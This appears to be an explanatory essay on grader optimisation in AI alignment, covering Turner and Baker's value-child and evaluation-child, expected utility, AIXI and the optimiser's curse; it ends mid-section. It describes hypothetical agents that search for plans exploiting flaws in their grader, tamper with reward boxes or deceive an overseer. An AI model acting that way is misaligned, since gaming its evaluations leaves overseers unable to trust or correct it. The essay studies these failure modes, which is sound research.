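# Grader optimisation and planning: must an intelligent agent maximise expected utility over all plans?

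## Plans, evaluations and the question at issue

Grader optimisation is a term from AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that pursue what their designers intend. An agent is a grader optimiser if its main or only aim is for some evaluation of its plans to come out high. Almost every agent that plans also evaluates its options. A person choosing a holiday, for example, compares a few and takes one that looks good. Using an evaluation in this way is different from wanting the evaluation to be high, and the dispute is about whether that difference remains as agents become more intelligent.

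Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, published three essays on the subject in 2022. In the first, he and Garrett Baker argued that an AI system whose goal is to find plans that a grader rates highly will look for plans that fool the grader, and that a system which rates every possible plan and executes the top one has much the same problem. They illustrated this with two imaginary schoolchildren, one who wants to work hard and one who wants his mother to rate him as hard-working. Turner found that many readers had missed the point, so he repeated it in the second essay, *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*. In the third, he tried to explain how an agent could work without needing a grader that cannot be fooled.

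### The parts of a planning agent

Suppose that Nora's father is visiting for a Saturday afternoon and she wants him to enjoy it. Three things occur to her: a walk along the coast, a film, and a long lunch at home. Each of these is a plan, meaning a sequence of actions that she could carry out. (A plan can also be a rule for acting, such as "walk if it is dry at noon, otherwise go to the cinema".)

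To choose, Nora has to guess what would follow from each plan. She knows the forecast, the reviews of the film and the state of her father's knees, and her world model is the part of her that turns this knowledge into predictions. She also needs a grader, which is any procedure that takes a plan and returns a score. Hers may be just a gut feeling about how good the predicted afternoon sounds. The actor is the part of an agent that proposes plans to the grader. It can also be a separate agent. If Nora's brother suggested plans and she rated them, he would be the actor and she would be the grader.

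Turner uses "grader" very broadly. He writes that the grading rule could be how highly Albert Einstein would rate a plan if he thought about it for a while, and that Einstein does not have to be alive for this. The grader can therefore be a purely mathematical function rather than a device that somebody could tamper with. Turner also sets aside the scores that engineers give a system during training, such as a point each time a robot touches a diamond. Those scores reshape the system, but whether the trained system then has any goal involving scores is a separate question.

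### Expected utility

Nora does not know whether it will rain or whether the film is any good. The usual way to score a plan under such uncertainty is by its expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines as a weighted average. List the possible outcomes, give each a number for how strongly the agent prefers it (its utility), multiply each number by the probability of that outcome, and add up the results. For a plan $p$,

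$$EU(p) = \sum_{o \in O} P_p(o)\, U(o)$$

where $O$ is the set of possible outcomes, $P_p(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ on the supposition that the agent carries out $p$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. In Nora's case the world model supplies the probabilities, and the grader supplies the utilities and does the sum. She puts the chance of rain at 0.4 and the chance that the film is good at 0.7.

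| Plan | Outcomes (probability, utility) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Coast walk | dry (0.6, 10); wet (0.4, 1) | 6.0 + 0.4 = 6.4 |
| Film | good (0.7, 8); dull (0.3, 3) | 5.6 + 0.9 = 6.5 |
| Lunch at home | pleasant (1.0, 6) | 6.0 |

If she maximises expected utility over these three, she goes to the cinema, which wins by a tenth of a point, although the best afternoon in the table is the dry walk. If the chance of rain were slightly lower, at 0.3, the walk would score 7.3 and she would choose it instead.

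The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If the utility of the wet walk rises from 1 to 2, the five outcomes keep the same ranking, but the walk now has the highest score, at 6.8. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example in which taking an umbrella beats leaving it at home by 5 to 4 under one set of utilities, but leaving it wins by 4.4 to 4 under another set that ranks the outcomes in the same order. The unit and the zero point are arbitrary, however, so Nora could double every utility and add seven without changing her choice.

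The formula does not require selfish preferences. Nora's utilities are about how her father's afternoon goes. Much of the later argument depends on the fact that they are not about the scores. $U$ takes an afternoon as its input, and Nora has not put a value on the 6.5 that comes out of the sum.

### Searching all the plans, or some of them

Nora scored three plans because she had thought of three. Exhaustive search means scoring every possible plan and executing the one with the highest score:

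$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} EU(p)$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of all plans available to the agent, and "arg max" (usually written "argmax" in discussions of AI) means the plan with the highest score.

That set is very large even for small problems. If Nora divides her four-hour afternoon into quarter-hours and has only five things she can do in each, she has $5^{16}$ plans, about 153 billion. Considering each one for a second would take her nearly five thousand years. Every further quarter-hour multiplies the number of plans by five, so a week of sixteen-hour days has more than $10^{313}$. A computer could go through all the plans for the afternoon, but not all the plans for the week.

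Local search starts from one plan and accepts changes that score better, without surveying all plans. Suppose Nora starts from the walk, which scores 6.4, and thinks of ending it at a café. That would raise the value of the wet outcome from 1 to 5 and the plan's score to 8.0, so she accepts the change. Setting off two hours later would mean walking back in the dark, which scores worse, so she rejects it. She continues until no small change improves the score. After looking at only a few plans, she has one better than any of her original three, but no guarantee that it is the best. If she had started from lunch at home, she might have kept improving the menu and never considered the coastal walk.

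AI textbooks describe the same trade. *Local Search*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, justifies giving up systematic search on the grounds that many spaces are too big for it and some may be infinite, so it will not cover enough in any reasonable time to give meaningful results. For optimisation problems, which an earlier edition covers in *Local Search for Optimization*, local search keeps the best option found so far and returns it when time runs out. The difficulty is knowing whether that option is the best there is.

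Both methods need a grader and can use the same one. An agent that plans by local search may calculate many expected utilities without maximising expected utility over all plans.

### Three different claims

The assertion that an intelligent agent must optimise expected utility over all plans can mean at least three things, and they need separate names.

- The claim about description is that the agent's choices can be represented as maximising some expected utility. Someone could, in other words, find probabilities and utilities under which whatever the agent chooses comes out on top.
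- The claim about procedure is that the agent's mechanism scores all plans and takes the top one.
- The claim about aim is that what the agent wants is a high score.

The behaviour of a machine that turns left at every junction can be described perfectly as maximising expected utility. If we assign utility 1 to any history in which the machine has always turned left and 0 to every other history, turning left has the highest possible expected utility at each junction. Yet the machine has no world model, has never compared two plans, and contains no score that it could want.

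Any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function, even that of a creature that merely twitches on the ground, which is the example in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* gives the reason: whatever history an observer records, the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above all others. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah used this to argue that a system is not goal-directed just because it can be described as a maximiser. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces his argument to the premises that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. The *Comment* accepts the argument as technically sound but holds that it misses a connection between goals and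 coherence arguments, which are arguments that an agent must act as an expected-utility maximiser or else accept avoidable losses.

The claim that an agent can be described as maximising expected utility is close to empty when utilities may attach to anything, including every detail of what the agent has done. It gains content once we fix what counts as an outcome. Suppose Nora's utilities may depend only on how the afternoon goes for her father. If she then prefers the walk to the film, the film to lunch, and lunch to the walk, no assignment of numbers fits her, because the walk would need a higher number than itself. When outcomes are restricted like this, the description is often false of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that expected utility theory makes faulty predictions about human decisions in many real-life situations.

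Even a good fit would not show how the agent works. An agent may be representable as having certain probabilities and utilities, but concluding that she really has them requires an extra premise, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Reality Condition. Several philosophers reject this premise because the same person can also be represented as someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability and who fails to maximise expected utility. Her preferences alone do not show which representation is right. An economist who only wants to predict what people will buy can accept this ambiguity, but it is probably a problem for someone who wants to know whether a machine will look for flaws in its own grader.

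The same search procedure can also serve different aims. Suppose that the walk, the film and the lunch really were the only plans open to Nora. Scoring all three and taking the top one would be an exhaustive search. Now she realises that her gut overrates anything with a view of the sea. Because she wants her father to have a good afternoon, she marks the walk down and repeats the same procedure, taking the new winner. If she only wanted a plan that her gut rated highly, she would have no reason to make this correction, and would welcome sea views as a dependable way to get high ratings.

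Picking the highest-scored plan from a long list can do harm whatever the agent wants, because that plan tends to be overrated. This is known as the optimiser's curse, and it is one of Turner's objections to exhaustive search. But the objection is to how the agent chooses, and it applies even to an agent with no interest in its own scores.

The aim can also be present without the procedure. A student who cares only about his mark might write one draft, change a paragraph to something he thinks the examiner would like better, and repeat. He wants a high score, but he searches locally and never surveys all possible essays. Conversely, Turner describes a person who considers a few plans, rates them by gut feeling and picks the best. She may even ask herself what would make her feel better about a plan. Turner does not count her as a grader-optimiser, because he applies the term only where high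 evaluations are "the motivating cause of planning", and she uses hers only to choose between plans.

Only one inference among the three claims is valid. If an agent scores every plan with one fixed expected-utility function and chooses the plan with the highest score, then its choices can be described as maximising that function.

Turner suspected that he and his readers disagreed because they pictured intelligence differently. He imagined a sceptic who agrees that it is hard to give an agent the right motives, but asks "What else could a smart agent be doing", if not optimising some expected-utility function over all possible plans? If the question is about how we can describe the agent's behaviour, the answer is "nothing else", but that is also true of the machine that turns left. If it is about the procedure the agent follows, the arithmetic of Nora's week shows that there are too many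 plans to search. The sceptic could instead say that exhaustive search is an ideal which agents approach as they get smarter. Turner rejects this more serious position too, denying that argmax over all plans is even a limiting model of realistic agents, which have to do their thinking inside the world they act on.

The question about aim matters most to anyone designing such a system. If every sufficiently intelligent agent ended up wanting high evaluations, an engineer who tried to build one that cared about diamonds would get one that cared about ratings of diamonds, however well the training went. Turner replied that he could imagine minds that plan and pursue goals without doing either of the things he objected to. He called his models of them partial. His most detailed example was a schoolboy who walks away from his friends before a maths lesson because he expects their talk about video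 games to distract him in class.

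## Two children: wanting to work hard and wanting to be rated as hard-working

The schoolboy who walks away from his friends is one of two children in a thought experiment that Turner and Baker introduced in the first of the three essays. A mother wants her son, who messes about at school and gets into trouble, to take his education seriously and have a good life. She has two ways of changing what he cares about, both unrealistic. She can make him care about working hard and behaving well, in which case Turner and Baker call him value-child. Or she can make him care, extremely strongly, about doing things that she would rate as working hard and behaving well, in which case they call him evaluation-child.

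### How the boys part

Every day each boy chooses a plan. Evaluation-child uses a mental model of his mother to predict how she would rate each plan he thinks of. The model predicts the plan's likely consequences, scores them separately for hard work and good behaviour, and adds the two scores. He chooses the plan with the highest total. Value-child considers the predicted day itself, and if a plan would have him slacking, he rejects it because he does not want that.

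Evaluation-child wants a high score from his model of his mother. She takes no part in this herself, and he could get the score without her ever hearing about the plan.

For a while both boys work hard and the mother relaxes. She is cleverer than her son, who can think of only a few plans, and she would rate highly only those in which he works. Then evaluation-child gets a little cleverer. His mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and without realising it she would rate a plan slightly higher if it kept her son near the teacher. His model of her has the same quirk, so he puts a little less effort into his work and a little more into being near the gym teacher. Later he deliberately studies the model, writing out its procedure as if it were a computer program, and discovers that people are flawed graders. The model might return a rating of ten million, for example, if he draws a certain sequence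 of marks on an unused blackboard and tilts his head 63 degrees to the left.

| Plan | Hours of real work | Rating from the model of his mother |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary school day, working hard | 6 | 8 |
| The same, with an hour near the gym teacher | 5 | 9 |
| Marks on the blackboard, head tilted | 0 | 10,000,000 |

The ratings follow Turner and Baker's figures, but the hours are illustrative. Evaluation-child starts with the plan in the top row because he has not thought of the others, and he switches to the lower ones as they occur to him. Value-child may also think of all three plans, but he keeps to the top one, in which he does the most work.

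A formula from the theory of learning agents helps to explain the quiet first phase. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, measure how badly an agent's goals conflict with its designer's by the average gap between their utilities:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\,|\dot{u}-\tilde{u}|\;\big|\;\mathrm{do}(\pi_1=\pi)\big]$$

Here $\dot{u}$ is the designer's utility and $\tilde{u}$ the agent's, both on a common scale. The average runs over the futures that the agent would bring about in the environment $\mu$ if it started with the rule for acting $\pi$. If the mother is the designer and the model's rating is evaluation-child's utility, the rating of ten million for the blackboard adds nothing to the gap as long as evaluation-child never goes near it. The gap widens when he becomes clever enough to act on what he wanted all along.

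Turner and Baker follow both boys until they are superintelligent. By then, evaluation-child needs only an argument so persuasive that his model of his mother gives the highest rating it can. Value-child has tried to stay hard-working as he grew up, because he would work less if he stopped caring about it. He slips occasionally, for instance by eating too many sweets and strengthening his taste for them. Turner and Baker claim that value-child has no reason to look for the marks on the blackboard, but they do not promise that he turns out well. Once superintelligent, he might transform the world in ways that nobody wanted.

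### A morning at school

Some readers doubted that value-child could exist, or could not picture how his mind would work. Turner answered in the second essay with a detailed story about the boy's first day at school after his mother has changed him. The story depends on shards, Turner's word for learned influences on decisions that are active only in some situations. Value-child has a new shard for hard work and an old one for video games.

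His friends greet him and start talking about Fortnite, a video game. He predicts that the talk will keep his game shard active, that he will daydream through his first lesson, maths with Mr Buck, and that he will not learn much. The predicted amount of learning is one of the things his hard-work shard responds to, and it is low. (Turner's text has the predicted amount of game-related thinking as surprisingly low, but the story only works if that amount is high.)

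The disappointing prediction triggers a learned habit of querying his world model for what the prediction depends on. One factor is the conversation around him. His friends' words prompt thoughts about the game, which lead to more such thoughts because they are enjoyable. Another factor is an assumption, left over from before his mother changed him, that he will pay just enough attention to avoid being caught out. This conflicts with a newer prediction based on his present values, and his world model discards the old assumption. He will try to concentrate, but he will still be distracted if he stays where he is.

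He can control whether he stays. The hard-work shard counts against staying, and his planning machinery acquires the subgoal of removing the cause of the distraction, which in practice means getting away from his friends. He asks Steven about the third maths problem and starts walking. The only part of this process he notices is that he feels uncomfortable and wants an excuse to leave.

The boy makes evaluations throughout this story, since he would hardly move if low predicted learning did not bother him. But he cares about the lesson rather than the prediction. He could try to raise the prediction another way, perhaps by training himself to believe that he learns a great deal while daydreaming, but his world model would predict less learning from that plan, so the hard-work shard would count against it. Turner and Baker write in a footnote to the first essay that value-child finds plans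 that he evaluates as good, but is not trying to find a plan that he would evaluate as good.

Turner calls the story speculative, and the boy in it is fictional. Still, it shows that we can describe planning in some detail without making a high evaluation the goal. It doesn't explain how a mother, or an engineer, would instil a hard-work shard.

The story also doesn't make value-child safe from his own mistakes. A commenter, tailcalled, imagined him reading some popular neuroscience and concluding that he gets distracted because nobody has operated on his brain to make him more hard-working. He asks a friend to do it, and dies. Turner agreed that this could happen and that the boy would be overrating the plan, but maintained that he was not seeking out such errors. That is a much weaker claim than saying he is immune to them. Since errors he doesn't seek can also be fatal, the practical value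 of the distinction depends on how much more dangerous it is to search for errors than to stumble on them.

### The definition, and two men called Bill

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, took Turner to be objecting to graders as such, or at least to simple ones that never change. After they talked, Turner decided his writing had been unclear, and in December 2022 he added a clarification to the first essay. Grader optimisation, he wrote, occurs only when the grader's output is "the main / only quantity being optimized by the actor". If he thinks of five things to do with his brother today and picks the one that sounds most fun, he is not a grader-optimiser. He would be one if his only goal in life were to find and execute the plan that he would evaluate as the most fun. In the first case he is a values-executor, an agent that pursues things in the world and uses evaluations only to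 choose among options.

Whether an agent is a grader-optimiser does not depend on whether it was trained with reward or whether it tampers with a physical grader. A robot trained with points might be a grader-optimiser if it came to care about points, but not if it came to care about diamonds. A grader-optimiser also does not need to break into the computer where its scores are kept, since it can look for plans that an untouched grader happens to rate absurdly highly.

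Turner gave his readers a short quiz on these ideas. In the first scenario, a man called Bill looks around his workshop and finds the windows shattered and his diamonds gone. He relies on habit because time is short and he expects that stopping to consider how best to think would leave him with fewer diamonds. He considers calling the police, then spends a few more seconds looking for a better idea. He avoids thinking up other explanations of where the diamonds went because he expects that doing so would slightly lower his chance of working it out in time.

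Bill is not a grader-optimiser, because he rates options in order to get the diamonds back. This is true even though he rates options constantly, rates ways of thinking about them, and has habits that come from a history of rewards. Turner mentions that Bill used to get less reward than he expected when he acted too hastily.

In the second scenario, Bill has only ever wanted to *think* that he has acquired real diamonds, and he does not care how. As a boy he would imagine a plan such as going to school and also having tons of diamonds, which briefly fooled him into thinking he had found a way to get them. Now he studies psychology and neuroscience to delude himself better. This Bill is a grader-optimiser, though Turner admits that the story leaves unclear which grader he is optimising for. It may be the judgement his brain will physically make later, or an abstract question such as whether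 he has come up with a plan he thinks is promising. When a commenter asked for a case of grader optimisation that was not wireheading (seizing control of one's own reward signal), Turner replied that the abstract version is such a case.

Shah asked what is wrong with the second Bill. Wanting to believe that one has diamonds seemed to him a perfectly coherent goal, and one that Bill might pursue very carefully. Bill might worry that, if he put electrodes in his brain, the person who felt the triumph would no longer be him, and he might research consciousness before going ahead. Shah's point is that a grader-optimiser can guard against mistakes too. Bill looks foolish only if we assume that he was supposed to be making diamonds. This seems to me a fair correction to any suggestion that grader-optimisers are confused, but it doesn't remove the difference between the two Bills.

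### Judging the future by today's standard

Evaluation-child resembles an older problem about reward. Suppose that engineers put the calculation of an agent's utility in a box, and that the box pays the agent rewards. Everitt and Hutter write the utility of such an agent as a discounted sum,

$$\tilde{u}_{RL} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{k} r_k$$

where $r_k$ is the reward that arrives at step $k$ and $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. The sum is the same however the rewards came about. An agent that discovers how to alter the box therefore has a reason to do so.

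Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, described a remedy, which he traced to Daniel Dewey, when he discussed a paper by Everitt and colleagues on agents that can modify themselves. The agent uses the box as it is now to judge each possible future, rather than predicting what the box will output later. If the box counts diamonds, the present box gives a score of zero to a future with a doctored box and no diamonds, so the agent gains nothing by tampering. This design is called an observation-utility maximiser.

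Turner replies that evaluation-child already works this way. The boy judges every future with his current model of his mother. Rewiring that model would not help him, because the current model would still rate the plan to rewire it. But the current model, unaltered, also rates the marks on the blackboard at ten million. Dewey's remedy removes the incentive to change the standard but does not fix flaws the standard already has.

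Value-child also judges the future by his present values, so this feature cannot distinguish the two boys. An observation-utility maximiser could have a utility function based on what the boy learns or on how his mother would rate his plans. The design specifies which version of the function the agent uses to judge the future, but not what that function measures.

### Two readings of "optimising a grader"

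Turner admitted to Shah that he was still somewhat confused about exactly where the line is, and that this was why he relied on examples. Shah could not form a coherent concept that sorted the examples as Turner did, so there may not be a line at all.

One commenter, probably Byrnes, thought that Turner was conflating two situations. In the first, a score in the brain determines which plans the agent carries out. For people, this score is roughly valence, the feeling that something is a good idea. The claim that people act on it is close to a tautology, because it means that they do what they feel motivated to do. In the second, the agent thinks about the score and does whatever will raise it. This describes a hedonist, someone who aims to feel very positive about his own thoughts, and most people are not like that.

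The commenter explained the difference by comparing an agent's world model to a map, with the agent's goals always somewhere on it. The goals could be in the part that represents diamonds, or in the part that represents the agent's own evaluating machinery giving a high score. In both cases the agent uses a score to choose its plan. Turner replied that he had kept expecting to find a disagreement but had not found one, and that he had no objection to the first case.

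Another commenter, probably Charles Foster, made the same point in the notation of expected utility. A grader-optimiser wants a high $EU(p)$, the number that the grader assigns to the plan, while a values-executor wants a high $U(o)$, where $o$ is the outcome that really occurs. Nora's film scored 6.5 because she gave it a 0.7 chance of being good. If she could talk herself into being certain that it is good, its score would rise to 8. The Bill on the bed would want to do this, but Nora wouldn't, because it would not improve her father's prospects.

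The two situations might still be connected. The commenter with the map saw obvious reasons why powerful learning systems could slide from the first into the second, though he did not think it inevitable. Whether the two are connected in humans depends partly on what valence is. One theory in the philosophy of mind treats it as a kind of command about experience, such as "more of this". If that is right and valence lies behind every decision, then we always act to secure certain experiences for ourselves, and everyone is a hedonist. On a rival theory, valence represents things as good or bad, so a person can be moved by valence and still want the things themselves.

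### The best plan in an envelope

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about alignment, raised the doubt from his own experience. The more plans he considers, the more likely he is to find an unusually good one, but also one that fools him into doing something very bad. He could respond by improving how he evaluates plans, so that he can safely search more widely. Dai asks whether it still makes sense to deny that he is a grader-optimiser if he ends up considering a great many plans.

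Turner said that it does, because the wide search is still a by-product of wanting something else. As a test, he asked whether a person with Wei Dai's strategy would strongly want somebody to hand him the plan he would rate highest. Turner's answer was no. The person might be curious about the plan, but he would not want it in order to evaluate it and carry it out.

Nora receives a sealed envelope containing the plan that her gut would rate highest of the 153 billion available for her Saturday afternoon. A grader-optimiser would want exactly this plan. Nora leaves the envelope shut because she knows that her gut overrates sea views and suspects that it has stranger weaknesses. With so many plans to choose from, the top-rated one probably came first because of one of these weaknesses.

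She can turn down the envelope's contents, which she would rate above everything else if she read them, because opening the envelope and doing whatever it says is itself a plan she can evaluate. She predicts that this plan would turn out badly for her father, so she rates it low. She chooses by evaluation throughout and still gives up the highest evaluation on offer, which is good evidence that the commenter's two situations are different.

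The test has limits as a general criterion because the answer depends on how many plans went into the selection and how far the person trusts their gut. Nora would happily open an envelope holding the best of her original three plans, and probably the best of twenty. A values-executor with complete faith in his own judgement would open the envelope even if the plan had been selected from billions, and he might regret it.

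The test also needs an agent that can think about its own evaluations. A simple diamond-seeking program with no model of itself would score the plan in the envelope, get a large number and go ahead. Shah argued that it makes no sense to speak of errors in such a program's grader, because the program has no other standard to compare it with. Only someone outside, such as the designer, can see an error. He added that an agent that can reflect may have to protect its values just as it would have to protect a grader. His example was an AI that wants diamonds and thinks of a way to save energy by allowing some impurities. It has so many factories that even a saving of 0.001% is enormous, so it has to work out how impure a diamond can be and still count as one. Shah suggested that we could describe the AI as searching for errors in its own concept of a diamond and then trying to defend the concept.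 Turner answered that an agent of this kind may come across such errors but wants to avoid them, while a grader-optimiser seeks them out.

Turner's third essay, *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, therefore limits its claim to agents that can think about their own thinking. Such an agent's values influence which plans it considers next. If value-child cares about learning and foresees that a line of thought would trick him into learning less, he has a reason not to start it. The essay concludes that the agent uses its values to optimise and does not optimise for them, so they do not have to withstand an attack.

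The envelope is a useful test for reflective agents. An agent that wants the envelope even though it knows its grader is unreliable is very likely a grader-optimiser. We learn little about an agent's aim if it accepts the envelope because it trusts its grader.

Wei Dai had spoken of improving his evaluations, and another participant asked what standard he was improving them against. Wei Dai could not say that he was approximating an ideal utility function, because he did not know what his was. One suggestion was to compare how good a plan seems beforehand with how good it seems afterwards. For example, a friend may persuade a man that he will like coffee, and the man may then try it and find it disgusting. The comparison reveals the mistake in that case, but it works less well for a plan that ends with the man brainwashed into contentment, because he would judge that plan good afterwards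 too.

### Direct and indirect goals

Shah restated Turner's distinction, while warning that he might have it badly wrong. In his version, an AI has a direct goal if its plans are selected for something like making diamonds, with that goal encoded inside the system. It has an indirect goal if its plans are selected for being rated as good by something outside it, such as a person called Alice. An AI that seeks Alice's approval has an incentive to trick her.

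This fits the schoolboys well, because evaluation-child's goal refers to another person, but it fits the second Bill badly, because he wants to fool himself and his evaluator is as much inside him as any goal. The map covers both cases, since the only test is whether the goal lies in the part that represents an evaluation.

Shah's version suggests an experiment in which only the evaluator changes. If the mother decides that piano practice is hard work and maths is not, evaluation-child will switch to the piano as soon as he finds out, while value-child will carry on with his maths. The commenter who was probably Foster had a similar idea about agents trained on CoinRun, a video game. If the coin is always in the right-hand corner, an agent may have learned to go to the coin or to go to the corner, and we can find out which by moving the coin. We can't run such an experiment on somebody's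 private gut feeling, because changing it would change which plans look best to both values-executors and grader-optimisers.

Shah accepted the difference but doubted that it makes direct goals the safer choice. He wrote that a perfect overseer is unrealistic, and so is instilling a direct goal exactly as intended. He asked why the mother would not end up with almost-value-child, who values doing challenging things that require hard work. This boy enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades, but does not want to deceive anyone.

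Turner replied that values do not have to be perfect. He had earlier compared two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one preferring pink stones and the other white. He expected that both would still make diamonds if they became superintelligent, but that an AI that cared about evaluations of diamonds would not. On this view, a slightly wrong value does limited damage, but one serious flaw in a grader can ruin everything once an agent is looking for it.

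The example is persuasive about pink and white diamonds, but it assumes a harmless error. Shah pointed to more serious ones. Someone training an AI might mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones, reward the AI for producing them, and end up with an AI that pursues pictures. Or the AI might learn to want pretty, transparent rocks, and later cover the universe in clear quartz. Neither AI would be trying to fool a grader. Byrnes made a similar complaint. If an AI's idea of a diamond differs from its programmer's, the programmer will feel that the AI has found a loophole, even though the AI thinks it has found a clever way to make diamonds. He thinks the conflict is still there when the goal is direct, but is out of sight and easy to forget.

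Shah also thought most AI systems of the near-to-medium term would probably have direct goals, even if people trained them with elaborate graders. In one well-known case, researchers used human judgements to teach a simulated agent to do a backflip, so nobody had to define one. Foster's reading was that the agent learned to do backflips, not to seek the judges' approval. Shah was reluctant to give up one advantage of indirect goals. If Alice does not yet know whether she wants diamonds or sapphires, she can give the highest rating to a plan that helps her decide.

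## A planner that scores every plan and takes the highest

Wei Dai worried that the more plans he considers, the more likely he is to come across one that fools him. An agent that does an exhaustive search considers every plan. Turner and Baker objected to such agents in the essay with the two schoolboys, arguing that nobody will write a grader that still works after something has searched every possible plan for the highest score.

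A commenter complained that the design being criticised is just the textbook definition of an optimal agent. The design is worth examining largely because people who reason about very capable AI often start from this definition and treat real systems as approximations to it.

### Counting the plans

An agent with ten possible actions at each of twenty steps has $10^{20}$ plans. A computer that scored a billion of them every second would take about 3,200 years.

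Those plans are fixed sequences. Suppose instead that the agent sees a red or green light after each step and can respond to it. A rule for acting must then specify an action for each of the $2^{20}-1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ situations the agent might face, so there are $10^{1{,}048{,}575}$ rules.

A program can sometimes find the highest-scoring plan without listing every plan. If it can prove that no plan beginning with a certain action beats the best one found so far, it can skip every plan that begins that way. Such shortcuts save time but return the same plan as scoring every plan would, so Turner and Baker's objection still applies.

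### AIXI

The ideal form of exhaustive search is AIXI, an agent that exists only as a mathematical definition. Marcus Hutter, whose later work with Everitt supplied the measure of conflicting goals, introduced it in 2000. At each step AIXI receives an observation $o$ and a reward $r$, and it chooses its action $a_k$ at step $k$ by the rule

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\big[r_k+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,T(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

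The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a computer program that might be generating everything the agent sees, and $T$ is a machine that runs $q$ on the agent's actions. The last sum includes only the programs whose output matches the observations and rewards in question. A program of length $\ell(q)$ bits gets weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so a 10-bit program counts eight times as much as a 13-bit one. AIXI therefore gives more weight to simple explanations of its experience without ruling out complicated ones.

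The square bracket adds up the rewards from now until the final step $m$. The rest of the formula works backwards from that step, averaging over what the agent might see, then taking the best action, and repeating both until it reaches the present. The result is the first action of the best rule for acting, judged against every world that a computer program could produce.

No machine can run AIXI, because some programs never finish and there is no general method for telling which. Turner and Baker call it a "spherical cow", a term for a model that simplifies reality too much. AIXI is also defined as if thinking took no time or energy, whereas a real agent uses both for each plan it considers.

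AIXI, as Hutter defined it, searches exhaustively, and it searches for reward, which is a kind of score. The example of the two schoolboys helps to separate these two features. One could replace the rewards in the square bracket with a count of diamonds without changing the search.

### An extra plan for free

Turner and Baker present the case for exhaustive search as an offer. Someone who has considered a few plans can check another without extra time or effort. They need not carry out the new plan if it is worse than the others, so there seems to be no reason to refuse. Accepting the offer repeatedly leads to a search of every plan.

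The reasoning fails because the planner compares plans by score rather than by true value. Adding a plan cannot lower the highest score, but a new top-scoring plan may be worse than the one it displaces. The reasoning would be sound if the planner compared true values, because adding an option cannot lower the true value of the best one available.

For everyday choices, Turner and Baker accept scoring every option and taking the highest. Turner gives the example of choosing between three research directions for the coming month. If he is grumpy while he considers the second, he may wrongly pass it over, but he does not expect the mistake to be fatal. They reject the method when an agent can do many different things at each step and the plan runs long enough for something interesting to happen, because the list of all such plans is bound to include adversarial inputs. These are plans that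 score high because they exploit a flaw in the grader.

They also hold that a simple goal does not help. They claim that a superintelligent search over a large space of real-world plans would exploit the grader even if the goal were to make diamonds, pet dogs, plant flowers, move a single strawberry or play tic-tac-toe. A tic-tac-toe program that considers only legal moves can search the whole game and play perfectly, because its grader only needs to detect three in a row. The problem arises when the plans can include anything a machine might do in the world to be credited with a win.

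### The optimiser's curse

Choosing the plan with the highest score causes problems even when the errors in the scores are unbiased. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that a decision-maker who takes estimates at face value and chooses the highest should expect disappointment. In their example, three options each have a true value of zero. The estimates are right on average, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision-maker overestimates the chosen option by 0.85 on average.

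The disappointment grows with the number of options. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, a forum post by lukeprog, quotes a textbook calculation that puts it at about 2 for thirty options. The same calculation gives 3.24 for a thousand and 4.86 for a million.

The curse weakens when the options differ in true value. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a column of simulated figures in their original paper for three options whose true values lie $\Delta$ apart. At $\Delta = 1$, the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. At $\Delta = 2$, those figures are 92% and 0.21. The original paper had understated the disappointment, giving 0.22 and 0.05.

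Options that are all worth the same leave a search with nothing to find. To see whether searching more widely does any good, let the plans differ. Suppose that each plan has a true value $V$ and that the grader adds an error $X$, so that the score is

$$S = V + X$$

Let $V$ and $X$ be independent normal variables, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The true value is the value by whatever standard the grader was supposed to capture.

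Take a plan with score $s$. Its value and its error have the same distribution and add up to $s$, so on average each contributes half:

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S = s] = \frac{s}{2}$$

The score has variance $1 + 1 = 2$, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$. Write $m_n$ for the average of the largest of $n$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The top score among $n$ plans then averages $\sqrt{2}\,m_n$, and the plan with that score has an average true value of

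$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,m_n}{2} = \frac{m_n}{\sqrt{2}}$$

A planner with a perfect grader would get $m_n$ itself.

| Plans considered | Average top score | Average true value of the chosen plan | Average true value of the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 30 | 2.89 | 1.44 | 2.04 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

Every score at the top is twice what the plan is worth, and the gap in points grows as the search widens, but the chosen plan keeps getting better. If the twenty-step agent searched all $10^{20}$ of its plans, the chosen one would be worth about 6.6. A planner facing the ordinary form of the optimiser's curse should therefore expect its chosen plan to be worth less than its score, but it should still keep searching.

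### One plan in a million

Suppose the setup is the same except that one plan in a million is worth −10 but always gets a higher score from the grader than the ordinary plans.

A planner who considers three plans will almost never meet one. The chance of meeting at least one among a million is

$$1-\left(1-10^{-6}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1-\frac{1}{e} \approx 0.63$$

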